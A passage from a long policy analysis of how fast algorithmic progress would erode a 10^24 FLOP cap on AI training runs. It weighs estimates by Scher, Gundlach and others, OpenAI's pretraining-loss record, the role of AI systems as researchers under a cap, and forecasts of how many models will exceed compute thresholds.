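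Scher also compared two individual models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which required no averaging. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, has 30 billion and uses only about 3 billion of them on each token. Training the newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute used for the older one. Yet in its "thinking" mode, where it works through a problem at length before answering, it outperformed the older model. A tenfold saving in seven and a half months equals about 40-fold in a year.

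The older model had no such thinking mode, so the comparison overstates the newer model's advantage. But Scher also compared the two base models, as they stood after pretraining, and found them very close in ability, so longer answers can't explain the whole saving. The pair is not a random sample, since he chose two models that were unusually efficient when they came out. Despite its advantage in training, the newer model costs more per answer, because it writes many more tokens at about the same cost per token.

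### The dispute over the method

A commenter on Scher's post argued that two large models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the high result because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the calculation without those models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but noted that removing just two models had changed the average quite a lot.

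That correction doesn't rule out the critic's related suggestion that catching up with Grok or Llama may differ from catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models are probably more efficient to begin with. A single rate describes neither case well. Scher's data can't be used to test this because those three companies seldom publish their training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If the dataset had included an estimate for o1, the line for that level would have started lower and fallen less steeply.

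The critic's broader complaint was that a reliable method would not yield such scattered results. The yearly factor ranged from 1.2 to numbers with 16 zeros, depending on the ability level and the models included. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in any particular figure, but argued that even the lower results mostly exceeded 3, his earlier estimate. That argument seems right provided that the noise does not all push in one direction, since a noisy method can still show that an old estimate was too low.

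Some of the noise in the data probably inflates the estimated rate of progress. The method selects the model with the lowest compute at each level, so if Epoch AI's estimate for some model is much too low, that model will set the record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a factor of about 200, largely because of wrong entries for two models. Missing data also distort the early part of the record. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models that passed the lowest of these scores earlier lack either a compute estimate or a score. The lines for these four scores therefore start too high and fall too steeply.

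Test scores can also mislead. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time, so a recent model may score as well as an older one without being as capable. Scher accepted both points. The index also puts older models at a disadvantage because it leans towards tasks that developers only recently began to train for, such as using software tools.

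Scher and the critic disagreed about how much the cost of running a model matters. Scher scored reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, at their highest level of effort, so part of the apparent saving in training comes from spending more when the model is used. He thought this mattered little for catastrophic risk, because many harmful tasks cost very little to run. One research team had used language models to write working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that today's models are far from catastrophically dangerous, and that running costs do matter on the hardest tasks they can do.

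A compute cap limits training, so a developer can legally train a modest model and make it more capable by running it for longer on each problem. However, anyone who wants to do this in secret still needs the chips to run the model.

The compute figures also generally cover only pretraining, even though later training raises the test scores too. Scher believed that the later stages added less than 10% to the compute for the great majority of his models, although Grok 4 was a known exception. As reinforcement learning grows, figures that leave it out will overstate the pace of progress under a cap that counts all training.

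Scher estimated that better algorithms would cut the computing a model needs by a factor of about 20 over the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2 and 200. Few people would want to base a law on such a wide range, but the older estimate of 3 is near the bottom of what he considered likely.

### Two forecasts that the new index cannot settle

Scher used his estimate to predict the least compute that any model would use to reach a score of 65 on the index within a year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and no model had reached that level with less compute. The critic responded with a forecast of the same minimum.

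| | Least compute by 29 September 2026 | 80% range | Implied yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 |
| Critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 |

The date has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so a score of 65 no longer represents the same level of ability. To check the forecasts, someone would have to run the 2025 version of the tests on the small models of 2026, or find DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new index and look for the model trained with the least compute that matches it. Either method would require a reliable compute estimate for every candidate, and an error in one estimate could change the result.

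The answer might not show which forecaster was more accurate, since the critic's whole range lies inside Scher's. It would be a better test of the older estimate. If the compute needed had fallen only by a factor of 3, the model needing the least compute would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is inside Scher's range but outside the critic's, even though the critic had called the method unreliable. The critic also cautioned that the forecast used Scher's data without checking it, and that benchmark scores would probably exaggerate the real progress in catching up.

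### OpenAI's loss record

All of these measurements end in 2025. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, partly to support his proposal for common limits. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

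OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). For almost three years after GPT-4, most new models had a loss close to GPT-4's, and the main exception was the much larger GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 by this measure. Then, in 2026, the loss dropped below 0.8.

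In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit the trend in loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

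OpenAI's chart shows dates but no training compute, and a loss can fall because of better methods, a larger run or both. The chart therefore does not show that algorithms improved seven times faster. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a catch-up rate or a frontier rate from the record.

In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) attributed the sudden drop to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for about two years. Once it did so, around March 2026, OpenAI could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. On this view, the fast line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. Under METR's two-line fit, the average fall from late 2022 to late 2026 is about 0.05 a year, more than double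 the slow rate but a third of the fast one.

Other evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. Two broad measures of ability, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no break in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers. Improvements in that skill could have kept test scores rising while the loss stayed flat.

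The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. The choice of test may not matter much for other companies' models. Ivanov got nearly the same results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* whether he tested models on code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

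Pachocki expects more advances, and wrote that a burst of fundamental ones in pretraining, comparable to what AI has recently done in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, every rate measured up to 2025 will understate later progress. The fall in 2026 could be the start of such a burst, but gw's explanation accounts for it without one.

### Gains that loss does not record

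OpenAI's models still improved during the flat years in its record. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A model with a lower loss can also have a lower ability score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists GPT-4.5 with a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but an ability score of only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

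Ivanov estimated how much of the progress happens outside pretraining. He fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base model's loss and their release date. The index uses the same method as Ho and colleagues' ability scale. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about half (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models overall.

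The factor of 3 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* counts only the savings in reaching a given loss, which is a good reason not to use it as a complete catch-up rate. If later training also makes a model of a given loss more capable, a developer can reach the same ability with a weaker base model that takes less compute to train, and the two savings multiply. For example, if pretraining methods save a factor of 3 and better later training halves the compute needed for the base model, the total saving is a factor of 6, before counting the compute used in the later training.

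### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic disclosed that some of the models it used to advance the frontier in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, which also suggests that better algorithms are reducing the computing a model needs. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on social media that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

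Training Grok 3 took more than 10^26 FLOP. A year or more later, Anthropic built more capable models with less compute, which is strong evidence that frontier algorithms were improving at a substantial rate at one leading company. The comparison isn't enough to calculate that rate, because Anthropic gave only an upper limit on compute for a group of models and no exact figure for any of them.

McCandlish's remark is also relevant to Scher's calculation. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of leading models, some of the lines in that analysis start too high, which makes followers appear to have reduced compute faster than they did. Researchers would also have underestimated the frontier rate, because the leaders would have used less compute than estimated to get their results. The two rates would then be closer together than the published estimates suggest.

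### Which rate applies to which cap

For the example of a ceiling run that needs 10^26 FLOP and a cap at 10^24, the estimates imply very different dates:

| Yearly factor | Basis | Years until the ceiling run is legal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pretraining only | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 2.6 |
| 10 | Ho and colleagues, median of direct comparisons | 2.0 |
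| 16 | Scher, median | 1.7 |
| 20 | Scher, overall judgement | 1.5 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 1.1 |

The catch-up rate is the right one to use for a cap whose ceiling is below what existing models can do. A developer trying to reach that ceiling can study those models, copy published recipes and train on the outputs of better models. The direct comparisons give medians of 10 and 16, but longer answers and tuning to benchmarks have probably inflated both. A factor of about 10 is a reasonable working figure, though the data do little to rule out 4 or 30.

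Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 a year, a model of the same ability would fit under the cap after about seven months. Even at a factor of 3 a year, it would fit after 15 months. An R1-level model is therefore probably legal under that cap already, so the cap can only limit models to a level of ability well above R1's.

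Supporters of a cap mostly worry about abilities that no model has yet shown. The catch-up rate may overstate progress toward these abilities, because nobody can distil a model that does not exist or copy a training method that nobody has found. The frontier rate is the better guide to how quickly the compute needed to first reach such an ability falls. The estimates closest to it are 3 and 6, and the events of 2026 suggest that 6 is the safer assumption. Both come from years when companies were free to train ever larger models, so they may not hold under a cap.

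An actor approaching an unknown ceiling still has some of a follower's advantages. Existing models can write training data, check answers and help with the research, and they become more useful as the best legal model gets closer to the ceiling. Once anyone has passed the ceiling, others may start to catch up at the faster rate, especially if the model or its outputs leak. A plan that relies on a factor of 6 therefore also relies on nobody else passing the ceiling first.

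If the ceiling is unknown, the compute needed to reach it is also a guess, and an error in that guess can matter as much as an error in the rate of algorithmic progress. If the dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, the cap in the example is effective for 2.1 fewer years when algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, 1.3 fewer years at a factor of 6, and one fewer year at a factor of 10.

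## Whether algorithms would keep improving under a cap

The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period in which algorithmic progress was measured. A cap would end that growth. Algorithmic progress would continue as before if it comes mainly from small experiments, but it would slow if it depends on ever larger runs. In that case, the cap would remain effective for longer than the measured rates imply.

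The evidence suggests that researchers could still find new methods under a cap, but that many would save less compute than they do in large training runs. AI systems that do research could offset some of the resulting slowdown in algorithmic progress.

### Developing new methods with little compute

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods in modern models. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, read the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had adopted. These include new model designs, ways of preparing text and ways of spreading training over many chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper's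 experiments and noted the combined speed of the chips.

Developing an algorithmic innovation often takes very little compute. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for a single run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers only had to test their speed. Such tests can still require many chips. Researchers tested ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among chips, on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

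About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute per project than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s per project. Both limits are much stricter than current proposals. Scher and colleagues propose a cap hundreds of times higher than GPT-2's training compute and would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring.

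The published experiments don't include failed attempts, later work to check that a method holds up in large models, or whatever the leading companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers who are short of compute would probably use it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used to develop each one grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap on single runs would still permit most of that work, since the compute is spread over many runs, but a limit on hardware might not.

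Barnett's count also gives every innovation the same weight, so a small change to the way a model rescales its numbers counts as much as the transformer. Half of the innovations could account for almost all of the progress or very little of it. The transformer could have been developed under both limits, which supports Barnett's view that a cap alone would not stop discovery. But the count doesn't show how much compute each method saves in a run of the permitted size.

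### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Their main example is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs, a common design for language models before 2017, process text one token at a time and keep a running summary, while transformers can access all the earlier tokens directly.

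The researchers trained small models of both kinds, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how the loss fell as training compute (F) increased. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted a minimum loss of 1.9. The rest followed two simple curves:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × F^(−0.067)

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × F^(−0.093)

The transformer's curve is steeper, so it saves more compute in larger runs. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs more compute than the transformer by a factor proportional to F^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or F^0.28, where F is the compute the LSTM would need. Each tenfold increase in F therefore almost doubles this factor. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. For models of the size developers trained in 2017, the curves imply that the transformer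 needs about 77 times less compute.

Algorithms can appear to improve when nobody has invented anything, because some save more compute at larger scales. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only trained larger models, its measured saving over the LSTM would still have risen every year. A compute cap would end that part of the measured progress.

Much of the progress in algorithms may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 a year. Measured in powers of ten, 88% of this reduction came from two changes whose value depends on scale: the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. An influential 2020 study had got that balance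 wrong, partly because its experiments were too small. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, all the methods together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, or 1.3 a year, which is no faster than hardware improves.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of a realistic cap. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow runs larger than the typical notable run of 2023, so a developer who obeys it would still get most of the benefit of the transformer. A more relevant measure is how much compute new methods have saved since 2017 in runs of a constant size. Excluding the transformer, the improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 10 at 2023 compute levels, or about 1.5 per year over six years.

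Other researchers have reached similar figures by different methods. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guessed that improvements to the core training method, apart from the transformer, had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. This is weak support, because Byrnes relied partly on Gundlach and colleagues' work and admitted to having no experience of training language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. The combined saving was smaller than the product of those two factors,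 and was equivalent to a factor of 1.57 a year.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, written for the research group Forethought, applied the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with every 7 months when compute grew. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute still came from the transformer.

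| Estimate | Size of run | Period | What it covers | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 10^16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | Methods, including the transformer | 1.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 2017–2023 | Methods, without the transformer | 1.5 |
| Byrnes | Not fixed | 2018–2026 | Core methods, without the transformer | Up to 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | Methods and data | 1.6 |
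| Forethought | 10^18 FLOP | 2017–2025 | Methods, including the transformer | 1.9 |

All of these estimates are well below the factor of 3 that earlier work found for pretraining. But they rest on small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves across about five powers of ten. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, their total of 3,360 would fall to 485 or rise to about 36,000. They also assumed that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters on each token, save a factor of 2 at any size. Forethought cites two studies that found savings of 7 and 20 times in larger runs. A saving of 7 times would raise the yearly factor from 1.5 to about 1.8.

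### Whether small experiments can reveal large savings

A method that saves little compute in small runs may also be hard to recognise. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, separates advances that help at any size from those that need a lot of compute to be useful. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, had no benefit in training at this size, though developers of much larger models came to rely on it. The team credited the transformer with reducing compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson concludes that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it.

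The researcher Tom Davidson objected that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. That is a good reply about academic groups, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow such experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' own work also supports Davidson's objection, since they needed only three days on eight V100s, an old type of Nvidia chip, to see that the transformer's curve is steeper. Researchers under a cap could likewise train several small models with each new method and compare the slopes. They would be more likely to miss a method that makes small models worse and helps only very large ones.

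DeepSeek-V3 shows what a developer can do with limited hardware. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, while Meta used 30.8 million H100-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. Still, the company found or refined them with far less compute than its American competitors had.

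Researchers may have preferred methods that suit large runs because budgets kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies had little reason to look for algorithms that work best in small runs while they expected to train larger models every year. Under a lasting limit, researchers might concentrate on getting more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Nobody knows how much they would find, because the best-funded laboratories have never had to concentrate on small runs.

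The slower rates of progress also understate the danger from methods that save more compute in larger runs. Suppose researchers working under a cap find a method that saves a factor of 10 in a run of 10^24 FLOP. If its advantage grows with scale as the transformer's did, it would save a factor of about 36 in a run that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP. Someone who illegally trained a model above the cap would then gain more from this legal research than one would expect from looking at legal models.

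### If progress depends on compute for experiments

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a stronger assumption, that compute for experiments is the only thing that limits research. They borrow a standard economic model of how researchers produce ideas:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiment compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast.

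The model predicts the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If OpenAI's compute spending follows the company's forecast, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the past trend suggests.

In the model, progress would slow but not stop if compute for experiments stopped growing altogether. In the simplest case, where λ and β are both 1, efficiency that had been growing by a factor of 3 a year would grow by a factor of 2.1 in the first year after compute stopped growing. Over four years it would grow by a total factor of 5.4, compared with 81 at the old rate. Growth in the fourth year alone would be a factor of about 1.3.

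The historical data can't confirm this model, because companies hired more researchers while buying more chips. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, and found that the length of task these models can complete grows with training compute roughly as they assumed. That test provides little evidence about whether research needs more experiments each year. In a variant of the model that also includes researchers, a company can partly make up for slower growth in compute by hiring.

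A cap on training runs would also leave much of E unaffected. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Under a cap, a company could use the chips from its largest runs for thousands of smaller experiments. So this model predicts a large slowdown only if the cap also discourages companies from buying chips or the law restricts the experiments themselves.

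### AI systems as researchers

Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, which already do some of the work of AI research. When Anthropic compared its Mythos Preview model with human researchers on research decisions in April 2026, the model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

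A training cap would not end work on better algorithms and might free up more chips for it. Companies could use the chips they no longer need for large training runs to run more copies of existing models. Each copy could suggest a change to a training recipe, write the code and test the change in a training run below the cap. As software improves, each copy needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies.

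Cunningham and colleagues calculated when such research would keep speeding up without any growth in compute or staff. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(gain in efficiency from more research) × (gain in research from more capable AI) × (gain in ability from more efficient algorithms) > 1

They put the first quantity at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure ability. Each point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was too high. However, the effect of each point seems to be growing. Below that 15% threshold, research continues, but its pace gradually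 falls if compute and staff are fixed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an intelligence explosion requires two things to improve quickly enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of such work that a given number of chips can deliver. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work limits progress. If it can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations based on recent trends. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments.

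In both calculations, better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers, so neither describes a world with a strict cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, new models would at first be weaker than existing ones trained with up to a hundred times as much compute. Unless the law let developers train the existing models further, the best AI researchers would get cheaper but hardly more capable until models trained under the cap caught up. By Tadepalli's reasoning, the tasks that AI researchers can't do would then limit the pace of algorithmic progress. This makes a runaway acceleration much less likely in the early years of a cap, though AI could still keep the yearly rate of progress well above what people would manage alone.

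Experiments with AI agents also show quickly diminishing returns. In a test by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found some speedups cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human work kept producing gains for longer. AI may do better at improving training data, because an agent can train small models on different datasets and compare the results. If data matters as much as Patel and Han found, this could be a large source of progress under a cap. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), limits on this approach will probably slow AI-run research without stopping it.

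### A much cheaper way to train

Someone might also discover a method that needs far less compute than anything in use today. In the running example, where the ceiling run needs 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, a single method that cut compute by a factor of 100 would immediately make that run legal. A yearly rate of improvement can't properly represent the risk of such a sudden drop.

Byrnes expects a new method to replace language models and reach human-level intelligence with very little compute. There is some reason to think this is possible, since a child learns to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a language model. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, also expects new ideas to matter more. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age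 of research from 2026. A cap would strengthen the incentive to look for new methods, because using one that needs less compute would be the only legal way to build a much better model.

The historical record gives less reason to expect a breakthrough soon that would threaten a cap. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress comes in rare jumps, and they think future progress may need new designs too. But the largest jump they measured, the transformer, reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 7.9 in their smallest comparison, and its advantage grew with compute. A method that threatened a cap would instead have to make modest training runs much more powerful. No single advance in language-model research has done that in the past decade. Sutskever's forecast is not independent evidence, since he has founded a company that depends on new research succeeding. Cunningham and colleagues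 think that AI agents could remain better at measurable optimisation than at major breakthroughs, so agents may be of limited help in finding such a method.

A new method is therefore a serious possibility but a poor basis for a central forecast. The possibility is mainly a reason to leave a large margin between the cap and the estimated ceiling run.

### A range for the rate under a cap

For abilities that no model has yet shown, a reasonable range for algorithmic progress under a cap is a factor of 1.5 to 6 a year, with about 3 as a central guess. The low end is close to what the studies of fixed-size runs found for pretraining, and assumes that little else improves. That is probably too pessimistic, because Ivanov found that about half of the recent gains in downloadable models came from outside pretraining, and developers could keep improving reinforcement learning under a cap. If such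 improvements saved another factor of 2 a year, the total would be 3. They might save less if, as Forethought suspects, reinforcement learning works poorly in small models. The high end is the frontier rate that Ho and colleagues measured without a cap. To reach it under a cap, AI research or a change of focus would have to make up for the whole slowdown.

| Yearly factor | Years until the ceiling run falls from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
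|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 |

Progress towards abilities that existing models already have could be faster, at least for a while, because developers could still distil those models if the law allowed it. Byrnes argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the price of using models of a given quality. But distillation depends on a supply of better models, which a cap would cut off.

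Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with recent methods, in larger runs of 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP, could narrow the range. The low end would become more plausible if the savings grew steeply with the size of the run, while constant savings would favour the middle or top. Tracking the best new model trained each year with less than 10^24 FLOP would be a more direct check, provided those models were not trained on the outputs of larger ones.

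AI companies could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve at several sizes of run, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, or simply asking managers what they could achieve with twice as much of either. If extra researchers, human or AI, helped almost as much as extra compute, Whitfill and colleagues' model would overstate the slowdown. If AI agents kept finding savings on tasks like NanoGPT as spending rose into the hundreds of thousands of dollars, even a factor of 6 might be too low.

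## Who could afford to pass the cap, and when

Many organisations can afford to pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that size costs a company with its own chips only about $1 million. The ceiling run is too expensive for most organisations for now. But if it costs $100 million today and algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 to 6 a year under the cap, the price will fall to $1 million in two to seven years. The need for skilled staff, experiments and chips could add another year or more.

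### Models, developers and able actors

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. Only twelve developers had made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. The other nine developers included Mistral in France; ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI in China; and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

More than twelve actors could probably have trained a model at that scale. Epoch AI counted Microsoft among the companies with enough hardware for such a run, but no Microsoft model is on the list. The list also omits states and cloud companies that own chips but don't train large models, as well as models that developers haven't released. For example, Anthropic's loss chart includes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. But a developer stays on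 the list even if it has since lost the staff or chips for another run.

### Forecasts of large models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. In April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute that AI developers would use each year. An earlier forecast had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which yields 4.1-fold. They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

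They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of 10 of the year's largest, and about 9% to models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest. The largest model's share had varied a lot, so they drew it at random, mostly from between 5% and 50%. Finally, they filled each size range with simulated models until its compute ran out, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

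| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives the median number of models released by each date and the range that covers 90% of the simulations. Kumar and Manning checked the method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell inside the 90% ranges. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

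Later evidence supports the forecast for 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's count of 33 models in mid-2025 was already within the range forecast for the end of that year. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models would probably pass that level within months. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 32 new ones during 2026.

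The forecast for 10^26 FLOP is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got a similar result of about 30 models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. But Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has only two models above that level, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If other leading companies have become as efficient, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will fall short of the forecasts, even though models are more capable than the forecasters expected.

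Both forecasts probably also miss many smaller models. They rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model only if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

Kumar and Manning also counted models by their distance from the largest run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of 10 of that run, with no clear trend from 2025 to 2028. So the number of models above a fixed threshold grows mainly because the largest runs move further beyond it, while the number of new models near the frontier stays about the same each year. A cap is also a fixed threshold, so each year it would hold back more developers who could otherwise have trained larger models.

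### When a $100 million run becomes affordable

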